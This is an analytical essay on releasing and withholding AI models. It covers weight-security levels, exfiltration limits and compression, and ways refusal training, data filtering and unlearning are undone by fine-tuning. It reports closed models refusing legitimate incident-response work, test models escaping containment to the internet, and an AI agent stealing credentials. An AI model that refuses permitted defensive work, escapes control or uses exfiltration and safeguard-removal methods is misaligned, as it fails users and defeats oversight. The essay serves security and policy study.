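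In one of Shevlane and Dafoe's examples, criminals used a synthetic voice to impersonate a chief executive on the telephone. The scam exploited the fact that people recognise one another by voice, which no update can change. In another, a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key. The only complete fix was to replace the locks, and locksmiths called him irresponsible. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publication would make security worse in a significant fraction of AI cases.

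They were writing about models that deceive people. The hacking models of 2026 attack software, so the analogy fits them better, as Mozilla's repairs to Firefox suggest.

Publishing a hacking model is different from publishing a software flaw because attackers can keep using the model to look for new flaws after any one flaw is patched. Releasing the model helps defenders only if they find and repair flaws faster than attackers exploit them.

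The difference between attack and defence is greatest in biology. Dario Amodei of Anthropic worries that capable models could help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials, while defending against it would take years even in the best case. He compares the defensive effort with Operation Warp Speed, the American programme to speed up COVID-19 vaccines. Publishing such a model would give both sides the same knowledge, but defenders would still have to develop, test, manufacture and distribute a vaccine.

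Alexander is less worried because he expects a small attack to serve as a warning. The non-state bioterrorist attacks listed on Wikipedia have a median death toll of zero. He expects AI to make such attacks twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times as effective, and he thinks governments would ban open weights after the first small success. He concedes that attacks are so rare, and AI is improving so fast, that the warning might never come. A ban would also stop only later releases. Models already published, including any stronger than the one used in the attack, would remain in circulation.

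### Hugging Face's defence

The best real example of a defender needing an open model came in July 2026. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, before anyone had traced the attack to OpenAI, describes how an AI agent uploaded a malicious dataset, stole credentials and moved through several internal systems over a weekend. It says the company's own AI-based monitoring raised the alarm.

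Investigators then had to analyze more than 17,000 recorded events, including real attack commands and exploit code. Closed models, which Fortune later identified as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, blocked this work. Hugging Face instead ran Z.AI's GLM-5.2 on its own computers and did in hours what would usually take days. This also kept the stolen credentials and the attacker's data inside the company.

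Others drew broad conclusions from this episode. *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* (Forlini, 2026) reports that David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said there was no reason to restrict American models on tasks that Chinese ones handle without trouble. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, said open models let defenders work "without asking anyone's permission". Willison (2026) called the episode the strongest case yet that unequal access to models harms security.

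Hugging Face advised defenders to test a model they can run themselves before an attack happens, but said the incident was not an argument against safeguards on hosted models. Both points seem right. Approved access to a less restricted closed model might have prevented the refusals, but only if Hugging Face had arranged it beforehand, and the company would still have had to send stolen credentials to another firm.

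The case gives weaker support for reproducing the strongest withheld models. Hugging Face's investigators were reconstructing an attack that had already happened, and GLM-5.2 was good enough to read the logs even though it was several months behind the best closed models at hacking. A defender who has to find an unknown flaw before an attacker does may need a stronger model.

The attackers were closed models that OpenAI was testing with their safeguards off. In Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026), Nvidia says that the risks of misuse "are not unique to open systems". That is true, but OpenAI was running the models and could stop them, whereas nobody has that power over an open model on a criminal's own machines.

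### The open letter and Amodei's answer

Eight days after Hugging Face's disclosure, a group of companies published an open letter against restricting open weights. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) traces the letter to the launch of Moonshot's Kimi K3, while the Trump administration was considering action against open models. An early copy of the letter, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, has 25 signatories. By 3 August there were more than 270, according to Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). They included EleutherAI, Hugging Face, Google, OpenAI and eight of Project Glasswing's 11 launch partners, which already had privileged access to Claude Mythos Preview.

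The signatories conceded that developers lose control of released weights and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. They argued that defenders need models comparable to the attackers', and that more outsiders can then find and fix problems. They also warned that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure. The suspension of Fable 5 in June supports this last point, because one government order cut off every customer at once.

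The letter's main precedent is open-source software. But most users of an open-source program want its flaws corrected, while someone using an open model to make a weapon will keep the dangerous version.

Anthropic was the only leading American developer that declined to sign, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026). Amodei replied on 27 July that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open weights, and that open models without dangerous capabilities were a public good. He thought barring American companies from using Chinese models would protect firms like his from competition but would not stop criminals, because they are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

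He agreed with much of the letter, including its points about competition and customers' control. But he rejected the claims that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop and that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He thought the opposite was at least as likely, and proposed mandatory safety testing for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, before release.

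Both sides had money at stake. Nvidia sells the chips that run open models, while Anthropic sells access to closed ones. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO Amodei doubles down on open-weight risk stance* reports that critics accused Anthropic of disparaging cheaper competitors. It adds that OpenAI was reportedly still lobbying against open weights after signing the letter.

Amodei's proposal treats open and closed models alike, but it might restrict open ones more. A developer whose hosted model proves dangerous in testing can still offer it behind safeguards or to approved users, while an open-weight developer might have to keep the weights private. In *Open Questions On Open Weights*, Alexander complains that Amodei supports models without dangerous capabilities but leaves readers to work out what should happen to the others. Amodei hopes that new training methods will make open models safer,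 but if they don't, his tests could gradually rule out the most capable ones.

The signatories didn't say whether any capability would be too dangerous to publish. They wanted protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms". That standard is reasonable for many software flaws, which the maker can fix after the first attacks. It is less suited to a virus that spreads between people, because the first demonstrated harm could be a pandemic.

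## Keeping unreleased weights from being stolen

A developer can withhold a model only as long as nobody steals its weights. A thief does not need to rebuild the model, distil it or wait for a rival to catch up, and can run it without safeguards or monitoring.

### One file on many machines

A stolen copy of the weights works as well as the original, and the developer may not notice the theft because it still has the original. The developer can't keep the weights only in isolated storage, because every machine that answers customers' questions has to load them. Encryption protects the weights in storage, but an ordinary chip has to decrypt them before it can calculate with them.

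*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) lists five settings where a developer may need to protect model weights: training, research, internal use, the public service, and the premises of customers who run the model themselves. A developer that rents another company's data centres also relies on that company's guards, staff and suppliers. In May 2025, developers sometimes still kept weights on researchers' own machines, including laptops, according to *Security*, a talk by a leader of a task force on protecting AI models.

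The defender's main advantage is the size of the file. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* notes that nobody can memorise terabytes of weights or pass them on in conversation, and that it is hard to move so much data unnoticed. Ideas are much harder to protect. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) notes that a short conversation or a glimpse of a screen can give away a valuable training technique. But a thief who learns only the technique still has to pay for the training.

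### RAND's five levels

RAND interviewed 32 experts and identified 38 ways to steal weights, including hacking, bribery and armed break-ins. It then set out five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each defined by the strongest attacker it could probably stop. Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | Main measures added |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack targets at random | Multifactor login, access logs, standard security products |
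| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Encrypted weights kept only on servers, a log of every sensitive action, an outside security review |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and insiders | A few central copies, restricted interfaces, approval by several people, background checks |
| SL4 | Leading state hacking groups in their routine operations | Isolated machines, a hardware limit on outgoing data, confidential computing |
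| SL5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | A completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone, protection equal to that for top-secret intelligence |

The last two attackers differ mostly in effort. RAND's SL4 attackers can run more than 100 such operations a year. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) describes an SL5 attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts working for years and up to $1 billion.

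A developer can't make up for a gap in one area of security by spending more on another. Excellent protection against hackers won't stop a bribed employee from stealing the weights, and RAND notes that the person offering the bribe can pretend to represent a cause the employee believes in.

RAND's experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed widely about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. The upper levels are therefore informed guesses about what would work. Developers could not easily test them, because the attackers they are meant to stop keep their best methods secret.

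### Copies, people and interfaces

Every extra copy of the weights gives thieves another target, so at SL3 the developer keeps the weights in a small number of centrally managed places. Making a new copy, for example to open a data centre, requires approval from several people, including a senior executive such as the head of security.

Changes to the code that guards the weights also need approval from at least two people, so one corrupt employee, or a hacker using one employee's account, can't weaken the protection alone. This safeguard fails if an emergency override lets someone skip the second person's approval. At SL4, the developer adds a waiting period of perhaps 24 hours so that an intruder who controls several accounts can't propose and approve a change overnight.

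RAND suggests that at SL3, no more than 20 people should be able to copy the weights and no more than 50 should work with them directly on an isolated network. Some experts said the weights could never be secure unless the developer cut the number of authorised people to the low tens, while others considered such a cut unnecessary or impossible.

A restricted interface eases this conflict by letting people use the weights without being able to read them. RAND describes three kinds:

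- The developer offers only a few reviewed functions. A customer can send text and receive text, and a researcher can fine-tune the model, but neither can ask for the weights themselves.
- Researchers can run any code they like on a machine that holds the weights, but the machine sends out very little data.
- Researchers work freely in a room with no network connection, and guards make sure that no storage device enters or leaves.

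The first option is the most convenient for customers, but its security depends on the reviewers. A function that returns a single number from the weights may look harmless to them, yet it could leak the weights if someone calls it a trillion times. The other two give researchers more freedom, but one has slow output and the other requires a trip to a guarded room. Many popular tools for studying and debugging models need full access to the weights, so they don't work with any of the three.

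### Limits on outgoing data

The weights of a model with a trillion parameters, each stored in one byte, take up one terabyte. Copying them out at 100 megabytes a second takes 2.8 hours. At one megabyte a second, it takes 11.6 days, which gives the developer much more time to notice.

RAND proposes far lower limits. One of its examples for SL3 is a research machine that sends out at most 400 kilobytes an hour. At that rate, a terabyte would take about 285 years to send. At SL4, the limit covers every connection to the outside, and hardware enforces it, so an intruder who controls the software can't raise it. RAND suggests a yearly total of perhaps 5% of the size of the weights.

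The developer needs an overall limit for all users combined as well as individual quotas. RAND also mentions giving each approved researcher a quota of one gigabyte a month, with at most 50 accounts. One corrupt researcher would need 83 years to take one terabyte of weights, but someone who controlled all 50 accounts would need only 20 months. They would have 60% of the weights within a year, far above the 1% ceiling that RAND suggests for this kind of access.

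Compression weakens the limit, because a thief doesn't need a perfect copy. RAND notes that models still work decently with only four bits per parameter. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a thief could shrink weights 16 to 100 times, cutting the time needed to steal them from months to days. Many models use 16 bits (two bytes) per parameter, so a 16-fold reduction would leave one bit. The table applies these reductions to the trillion-parameter model.

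| Bits kept per parameter | Size | At 100 MB a second | At 1 MB a second | At 50 GB a year (the 5% limit) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1,000 GB | 2.8 hours | 11.6 days | 20 years |
| 4 | 500 GB | 1.4 hours | 5.8 days | 10 years |
| 1 | 125 GB | 21 minutes | 35 hours | 2.5 years |

The last row is the least certain, because Brown and colleagues ran their main tests on open models with only 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters. They found signs that bigger models compress better, but they got these by comparing the compressed weights with the originals, not by testing a large model's answers. RAND had already advised developers to assume that the useful part of the weights is at most a tenth the size of the file. On that assumption, the 5% limit for a terabyte model would be five gigabytes a year rather than 50.

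Legitimate traffic is a bigger problem for a public service. A user who reads 5,000 words of output a day receives about 30 kilobytes of plain text. A hundred million such users would receive three terabytes a day, three times the size of the weights. Under a limit of 50 gigabytes a year, one protected site could serve only about 4,600 such users, and far fewer if they wanted pictures or video. RAND's experts disagreed sharply about whether such limits can work without severely harming legitimate use. These figures suggest that both sides are partly right, since a strict limit is practical for a research machine but not for a mass-market chatbot.

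A popular service therefore has to check what it sends out as well as how much. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) proposes a separate server that looks for weight data hidden in the model's answers. In the paper's example, this check lengthens a theft from two days to more than a year. The developer can also hold back any answer that fails the check and generate it again. But the check covers only theft through the model's answers, and developers need other defences too, according to the paper.

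Withholding a model makes it easier to protect in this way. A developer that serves a few hundred organisations can set a much lower limit than one that serves the public, and can more easily recognise unusual traffic.

### Confidential computing

Confidential computing protects weights while a chip is using them. The chip has a sealed area that the rest of the computer can't read, even if an intruder has taken over the operating system. The weights arrive encrypted, the chip decrypts them only inside the sealed area, and the key never leaves it. The chip will run only approved code with a valid digital signature, and that code can send out the model's answer but not the weights. The chip can also prove to a remote computer that it is genuine and is running the approved code.

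RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that this was an important next step. It would reduce the number of people and programs a developer has to trust, because an administrator could maintain a machine without being able to read the model on it. This matters especially when the machine belongs to a cloud company.

In 2024 RAND considered the technology too immature for full commercial use on AI chips, and noted that existing versions didn't protect against someone with physical access. Thiergart and colleagues still found gaps in March 2026. Nvidia's Blackwell chips rely on the computer's main processor for part of their protection, and commercial products don't claim to protect against physical attacks. They also don't stop someone from combining several permitted operations to extract data that no single operation would reveal.

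A developer can't fix these problems with a software update. Chip makers take years to design new security features, so a developer has to ask for them long before it needs them.

### Work on the highest level

In 2024 RAND wrote that SL5 was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo, who led the RAND study, proposes a national effort to reach it.

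Thiergart and colleagues have drafted a more detailed design for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that works with engineers from AI developers, data centre companies and governments. The design isolates the whole research network from the internet. Within that network, the weights stay in "weight enclaves", each in a single building, where machines run only tested and signed code. A physical device limits how much data can leave an enclave. Researchers run most experiments outside the enclaves, and staff move large amounts of data between enclaves on encrypted drives.

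This could make it impossible to train one model across several sites, because the sites must constantly exchange large amounts of data. Thiergart and colleagues speculate that some kinds of training might still work if the data were delivered on drives once a day. They also doubt that a private company can vet its staff well enough without government help.

A model on such a network can't serve the public. The draft is meant for a developer close to automating AI research, who would earn more by using its best model to improve its successors than to answer questions. The draft also treats a model that tries to copy itself off the network as a kind of insider threat, but it doesn't yet include specific measures against this.

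By August 2026 RAND was more optimistic about a narrower task. Its *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) says that developers could use existing technology to build SL5 centres for running finished models. This contradicts RAND's earlier view less than it seems to, because the centres would have limited connections, fixed software and very restricted entry. Those limits would suit an emergency service or a defence ministry but not a research laboratory. The claim still has to be tested by building such a centre, and RAND recommends detailed designs and prototypes.

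Official standards are less advanced. In July 2026 the US standards agency, NIST, held a workshop on AI data centre security. The agenda (NIST, 2026) includes talks on a RAND standard for SL3 and on the SL5 draft. NIST then published the first draft of its own analysis of these data centres, according to the law firm Wiley's *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026).

### What developers claim

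When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it said it had more than 100 security controls, including two-person approval for access to the weights and early limits on the rate of outgoing data. Anthropic aimed to stop criminal groups and most insiders, but not the most sophisticated insiders or states that specifically target the company. This goal is close to RAND's SL3, but omits some of the insiders that SL3 covers.

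OpenAI tightened its controls after the Hugging Face attack in July 2026. According to Conger's *Autonomous Threat*, it had been testing GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger unreleased model in a closed environment, but the models found an unknown flaw, escaped and reached the internet. Nobody has said that any weights left the company, but the episode is a bad sign for weight security, which also depends on barriers that can hold against a determined attacker, inside or outside.

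OpenAI's security chief and Anthropic's deputy security chief contributed to the SL5 draft, though this doesn't commit their companies to it. The task force hopes to make SL5 possible by 2028 or 2029, so its members don't expect developers to meet it yet.

Outsiders can't verify much of this. The speaker in *Security* could only estimate how well developers were protected, because it was "not publicly stated anywhere". Some secrecy is sensible, since a full description of the defences would help a thief. But RAND's levels already include outside review, and by SL3 the reviewers should be an elite team with access to the system's design and code. A developer could publish the level such a team had confirmed without revealing how the defences work. Otherwise, the public has to take the company's word for its security, much as it does when a company calls a model too dangerous to release.

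### Known thefts

No theft of a leading closed model's weights by outside hackers is publicly documented. RAND counted one case, "and arguably two", in which one of the best models of its time had leaked irreversibly. The first was LLaMA, which Meta had already given to approved researchers. The second was a Mistral model. Mistral's chief executive confirmed that leak in January 2024 and blamed an employee of a customer with early access. Both leaks came from people who had received the weights from the developer, so they are better evidence of the risk of sharing weights than of the risk of outside hacking.

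The lack of known hacks is only weak evidence that none has happened. National security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the best-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. RAND adds that most intrusions by advanced, persistent attackers go undiscovered for years. A government that stole a model would also have good reason to use it quietly rather than post it online. But a criminal who wanted money or attention would probably reveal the theft, so the lack of known hacks is better evidence against theft by criminals than against theft by states.

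A developer could make a stolen copy easier to recognise by hiding a mark in the weights. Brown and colleagues found that this takes few resources and is reasonably robust. The mark would help an investigator establish where a copy came from, but it would not stop the copy from working.

### What security costs

High security slows research because engineers wait for approvals, lose some of their favourite tools and can't take work home. After the July escape, OpenAI said it was imposing strict controls "at the cost of research velocity". The measures that RAND's experts disputed most were the ones expected to hurt productivity and collaboration. RAND also suggests that an SL3 security team have at least two dozen people, or 5% of the company's staff if that is more.

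Investigating an alarm is also expensive. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* notes that ordinary monitoring may not cope with the volume of data in an AI data centre, and that isolating suspicious machines wastes computing time. If each chip costs $2 an hour, stopping 100,000 chips for a day would cost $4.8 million. Because the alarm may be false, a manager facing that cost will be tempted to let the machines run.

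Companies also compete, and one that accepts these delays alone may fall behind a less careful rival. This is a reason for common rules, but it doesn't justify skipping the cheaper measures. Keeping weights off laptops, requiring a second person's approval and tracking every copy cost little compared with a training run that costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

For the expensive measures, the SL5 Task Force proposes that developers prepare the parts that take longest now, such as buildings and chips, so that they can switch to SL5 within six months. Research could then continue at nearly full speed until a model needed the protection.

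Six months may be too long. Anthropic had its first Mythos-class models in February 2026, and by late August anyone could download a model that nearly matched Mythos Preview at building exploits. If Anthropic had begun switching in February, it would have finished at about the time this ability became widely available. To finish in time, a developer following the task force's plan would have to start before it had the model, based on a forecast of what the next training run would produce.

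## Safeguards built into released weights

Once someone has downloaded or stolen a model's weights, the only remaining protection is what the developer built into them. The most common safeguard is training the model to refuse dangerous requests, and it is also the easiest to remove.

### Why refusals don't bind whoever holds the weights

Developers first train a model on a huge collection of text and then train it to refuse dangerous requests. This second stage mostly changes the model's behaviour rather than its knowledge, so a chatbot that refuses to explain how to make a nerve agent may still contain a good deal of information about making one. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of models, describes safety training as often a "wrapper" around abilities that remain. Someone who has the weights can alter them until the model stops refusing,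 usually without adding new knowledge.

Some developers also supply a separate filter that screens requests and answers. Casper and colleagues point out that users can easily disable the filter, since they decide which programs to run.

Abliteration is a method for removing a model's refusals. In May 2026 Hugging Face listed over 6,000 models altered this way, up from about 600 in 2024, according to *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, an NPR story on WXXI News. Many of these are probably variants of the same few originals, so the count better reflects how easy the method has become than how many people use the results. Noam Schwartz, whose company Alice tests models for safety, told NPR that anyone with a $400 laptop can now do what used to require a senior data scientist.

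These models run on people's own machines, so the evidence about their use is mostly anecdotal. Somebody in a pro-ISIS chat room claimed to have researched explosives with an "uncensored" model. The models also have legitimate uses, such as helping police simulate a terrorist attack. Security researchers need a model that will discuss exploits, and when Hugging Face was investigating a break-in, closed models refused to help.

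Users can also weaken a model's refusals by accident. Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* summarises joint guidance from Microsoft and Nvidia, which warns that fine-tuning a model, merging it with another or compressing it can weaken its protections without reducing its performance. A hospital that adapts a model to its own paperwork could therefore make it refuse fewer harmful requests, and might not notice.

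### Leaving dangerous material out of training

Removing a model's refusals won't reveal something it never learned. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), by a team including researchers at EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute, tested this idea on biology.

The researchers trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. One model was trained on the full collection of text. For the others, they first removed documents on biological topics that might help someone make a weapon. A simple program searched every document for words on a blocklist, such as "pathogen", and cleared more than 90% of them without further review. A small AI classifier could then check the flagged documents and restore the harmless ones. The strictest version skipped the classifier and removed every flagged document, about 8% to 9% of the total. Filtering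 took less than 1% of the computing needed for training.

O'Brien and colleagues tested what the models had learned with WMDP-Bio, which has multiple-choice questions about fairly harmless facts that stand in for dangerous ones. Always choosing the longest answer scored 46%, while guessing among four options should score 25%. The researchers therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and also ran a version in which the model never saw the options side by side. On that version, the filtered models did no better than chance. The researchers observed no decline in the filtered models' performance on general tests of knowledge, reading and common sense.

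O'Brien and colleagues then tried to teach the filtered models the missing knowledge by fine-tuning them on about 300 million tokens of text related to biological threats. The fine-tuning ran for 10,000 steps, each of which adjusted the weights using a small batch of examples. The models showed substantial resistance throughout. Earlier safeguards, added after the main training, had consistently failed within several hundred steps.

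The filtered models could still use dangerous knowledge if somebody supplied it, which was a serious weakness. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered well when the prompt included the relevant abstract. The researchers reply that a person who can find the abstract can also read it, so the model adds little. This argument is fair for a single fact, but weaker if the model can make sense of many technical papers that the person couldn't follow.

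A company that hosts a filtered model could use this weakness. O'Brien and colleagues suggest letting only trusted users access a database that supplies the missing knowledge. This would be a form of gated access that restricts the database rather than the model.

The researchers also tried teaching the models false biology, on the theory that false information would be harder to correct than gaps in knowledge. This didn't work, and training on the false documents often raised the models' scores, possibly because it made them more familiar with the subject in general.

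The main doubt about *Deep Ignorance* is whether its results apply to the models people worry about. Its models were small, had no training as chatbots and answered only multiple-choice questions. Casper and colleagues note that OpenAI's researchers found a version of filtering ineffective in gpt-oss, a far stronger model. Developers seldom disclose how much they filtered, so it is hard to tell whether the approach itself failed there or was poorly carried out.

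### Filtering words instead of documents

Removing whole documents from training data wastes useful text and can still miss dangerous passages in otherwise ordinary pages. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens instead. Part of their motivation was a surprising result from OpenAI's GPT-2, whose paper had Radford as lead author. The model learned from English web pages but picked up basic French from phrases occasionally quoted in them.

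Rathi and Radford used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge because their models, with at most 1.8 billion parameters, were too small to show any dangerous ability. A classifier labeled each token using the words on both sides of it, because "virus" can refer to a disease or to malicious software. In the most thorough version, they replaced every medical token with a blank and trained the model on the rest of the page.

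The largest model trained on blanked-out text predicted medical text only about as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing. When whole documents were removed instead, the filtered model matched an unfiltered one trained with about one-thirtieth of the computing. The model trained on blanked-out text scored close to chance on two medical exams and lost a little ability in biology, but nothing noticeable in other subjects. Both kinds of filtering had more effect on bigger models.

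The factor of 7,000 measures how poorly a model learns medicine from text with the medical content removed. It does not measure the compute an attacker would need, because an attacker would fine-tune the finished model on medical text, which takes much less.

Another worry was that a model with no knowledge of a subject wouldn't know when to refuse. After the same refusal training, the model with blanked-out tokens refused medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered one, with no notable increase on ordinary questions. Rathi and Radford think it learned to tell words it had trained on from words it hadn't. The model trained with whole documents removed refused ordinary questions nearly as often as medical ones. At least in this experiment, a developer that filtered carefully could still teach the model to refuse.

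### Training a model to resist retraining

A developer that has already trained its model can try to make the safeguards harder to remove. The best-known early attempt was TAR, published by Tamirisa and colleagues in 2024. TAR simulates attacks during training and adjusts the weights so that those attacks achieve little.

Later that year, Qi and colleagues tested the durability of such defences and found that small changes in how they ran an attack could make a defence fail. TAR also made the model less fluent and worse at unrelated tasks. In a review of the field, Casper and colleagues found that researchers often claimed their defences could withstand thousands or tens of thousands of steps of fine-tuning, while outside testers found that the best ones lasted several hundred.

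Part of the trouble was that each team chose its own tests. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) applied the same nine kinds of tampering to 21 open-weight models, five of which had extra defences. They tried up to 40 settings for each attack, as a determined attacker might. They scored the models' answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, giving higher scores to answers that complied and were specific and convincing. An attack counted only if the model kept at least 90% of its score on a general knowledge test, because a model that complies but has lost its general abilities is of little use to an attacker.

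Every model scored above 0.74 under at least one attack. TAR was the best defence by this measure, lowering the highest score under attack for Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 0.88 to 0.76. But even before any attack, the model with TAR scored only about 0.18 on general knowledge, compared with 0.45 for the undefended model. Few people would choose to use such a model, so releasing it would serve little purpose.

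Hossain and colleagues also applied seven defences themselves, and none withstood the full set of attacks. Defences did better against a much weaker attack, which used at most 64 steps and a training set that was only 2% harmful. With careful tuning, a defence called Booster cut the score after this attack from 0.56 to 0.07 on one model, but only from 0.56 to 0.41 on another. Such defences might therefore be useful when a careless customer's data contains a few harmful examples, but they do little against a deliberate attacker.

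Most of these models had no more than 8 billion parameters. In a smaller test, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model reached 0.93, so there is no sign that size alone protects a model. But the benchmark measures only whether models keep refusing, and Hossain and colleagues didn't test models that had never learned the dangerous material.

### Unlearning

A developer can also try to remove knowledge after training, which researchers call unlearning. This would let the developer train one model on everything and delete the dangerous parts before release. One leading method, RMU, retrains the model so that dangerous text produces meaningless internal activity, while the model's response to other text stays the same.

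Rathi and Radford compared RMU with filtering by fine-tuning each model on medical text until it matched the unfiltered model. At 1.8 billion parameters, undoing RMU took far less text than undoing the best kind of filtering.

| Safeguard on the 1.8-billion-parameter model | Text needed to undo it, compared with RMU |
|---|---|
| Unlearning with RMU | 1 |
| Removing whole documents | 1.5 times as much |
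| Letting the model read medical tokens but not learn to predict them | 3 times as much |
| Replacing medical tokens with blanks | 13 times as much |

Before the attack, the model treated with RMU appeared to have far less medical ability than the filtered models, but it regained that ability almost immediately. A test of the finished model can therefore be badly misleading about how long a safeguard will last. Bigger models also needed less text to recover, relative to their original training, under all four safeguards, and RMU weakened fastest as model size increased.

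O'Brien and colleagues tested a related method, circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful text. Its advantage over filtering was that the model did poorly on biology questions even when given the relevant abstract. But fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia articles quickly undid circuit breaking, so an attacker could remove it without any dangerous text. The same fine-tuning did not give the filtered models the knowledge they lacked.

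Models with both methods resisted more kinds of prompting than models with either alone. However, every combination failed when O'Brien and colleagues first fine-tuned the model and then gave it the abstract.

### Where filtering fits the danger

Filtering training data seems to work best when the danger depends on precise facts found in relatively few documents. It works poorly against general tendencies such as rudeness or a willingness to help with harmful requests, which a model can learn from almost any part of the data. In some experiments, models trained on smaller amounts of toxic text were easier to trick than models trained on more. Casper and colleagues add that the effects of filtering seem to last when it removes an entire scientific field, but not when it removes only a niche topic within one.

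Evo 2, a DNA model that the Arc Institute released in 2025, is a less encouraging example from biology. It predicts the letters of a genome much as a language model predicts words. Its developers trained it without the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes humans, other animals and plants. As they intended, the released model was bad at predicting those viruses' sequences.

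James Black and colleagues then fine-tuned Evo 2 on the genomes of 110 viruses that infect people. It became better at predicting viral sequences it hadn't seen, and gained a slight ability to recognise mutations that help the COVID-19 virus escape the immune system, scoring 0.6 where guessing scores 0.5 and perfection scores 1. This is a long way from designing a virus, but it shows that fine-tuning can partly undo the omission of viral genomes from the training data. Those genomes were easy to get because scientists publish many of them in open databases, whereas good text about making weapons is presumably much scarcer.

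Filtering training data works least well for cybersecurity. Casper and colleagues consider it an open question whether filtering can limit abilities as closely intertwined as attacking and defending software. A programmer who repairs a memory error has to understand how it happens, which is much of what an attacker needs to know. Even if a developer deleted every hacking tutorial, a model might still work out the techniques from manuals, bug reports and ordinary code. To prevent that, the developer would have to delete much of the data that makes the model good at programming, which is often the main thing the developer sells.

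A hacking model also usually gets the information it needs while it works, because the attacker gives it the target's code or lets it explore the target's network. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models failed in this situation.

The developer can still choose not to train the model specifically to hack. Outsiders may find this training hard to add, judging by how little OpenAI's worst-case fine-tuning improved gpt-oss at hacking. But general weaknesses were the main limit on that model, so hacking ability will probably improve as models get better at long tasks, even if developers leave out hacking-specific training.

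### Image and video models

Image generators provide the longest record of what filtering does after a release. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (Kamachee, Casper and colleagues, 2025) compares three generations of Stable Diffusion. Stability AI trained the first on web images that included a lot of sexual material, then filtered that material out for the second, released in November 2022. Many users complained, and the company apparently included it again in the training data for the third, SDXL.

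Kamachee and colleagues counted the altered versions of each model on Civitai, a site for sharing image and video models. The table's last column is calculated from their counts and ratios.

| Generation | Sexual material in training | Altered versions tagged as sexual | Ratio to other altered versions | Other altered versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1 | Yes | 37,075 | 0.49 | About 76,000 |
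| Stable Diffusion 2 | Filtered | 186 | 0.20 | About 900 |
| SDXL | Apparently yes | 19,015 | 0.69 | About 28,000 |

The number of sexual versions fell by a factor of about 200 between the first generation and the second, but the number of other versions also fell, by a factor of about 80, so hardly anybody was adapting Stable Diffusion 2 for any purpose. The ratio of sexual to other versions is a fairer measure of the filter's effect, and it fell by more than half. Kamachee and colleagues acknowledge that changes in the model's design or in users' tastes may also have contributed.

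The filter probably caused some of the model's unpopularity. One Reddit user wrote that people had abandoned the model because it couldn't make sexual images, though another also complained about its pictures of celebrities and its imitations of artists. A developer that filters may therefore lose users to one that doesn't, including users who want nothing illegal.

Developers of video models seem to be repeating the early pattern. Kamachee and colleagues examined ten popular open-weight families and found that people used four of them disproportionately for sexual content. Alibaba's Wan 2.x accounted for 62% of the sexual models they found on Civitai and an archive of the site, but 41% of the other models there. Wan's technical report has one sentence about filtering sexual material, and the filter can't have been very strong given how people use the model.

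None of the ten developers' reports mentioned unlearning, staged release or testing the model after hostile fine-tuning. Kamachee and colleagues wrote to all ten, but only the developers of CogVideoX replied, saying briefly that they had done some filtering and testing. The others may have taken precautions without describing them. Kamachee and colleagues conclude that a company that releases the weights of a realistic video model without filtering or later safeguards foreseeably contributes to harm it could have reduced.

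Filtering a new model prevents less harm if people can still use an older, unfiltered one. People who disliked the second version of Stable Diffusion, for example, could go on using the first. Filtering prevents little harm while an equally good unfiltered model is easy to find. It matters more when the new model is clearly better, because an abuser then has to choose between worse pictures and the work of retraining.

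### The price of undoing a safeguard

Casper and colleagues accept that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any safeguard, so the practical aim is to make undoing it expensive. The computing alone is still cheap. O'Brien and colleagues' 10,000-step attack took about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 chips, which would cost about $100 if each chip rents for $3 an hour. At the same rate, 300 steps, enough to defeat many of the older defences, would cost about $3. Filtering the training data therefore raised the computing cost more than thirtyfold, but most people with the necessary skills could still afford it.

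Retraining a model a hundred times larger on the same text would cost roughly a hundred times as much, or about $10,000. That is only 1% of the computing budget that OpenAI gave its hypothetical attacker when it tested gpt-oss.

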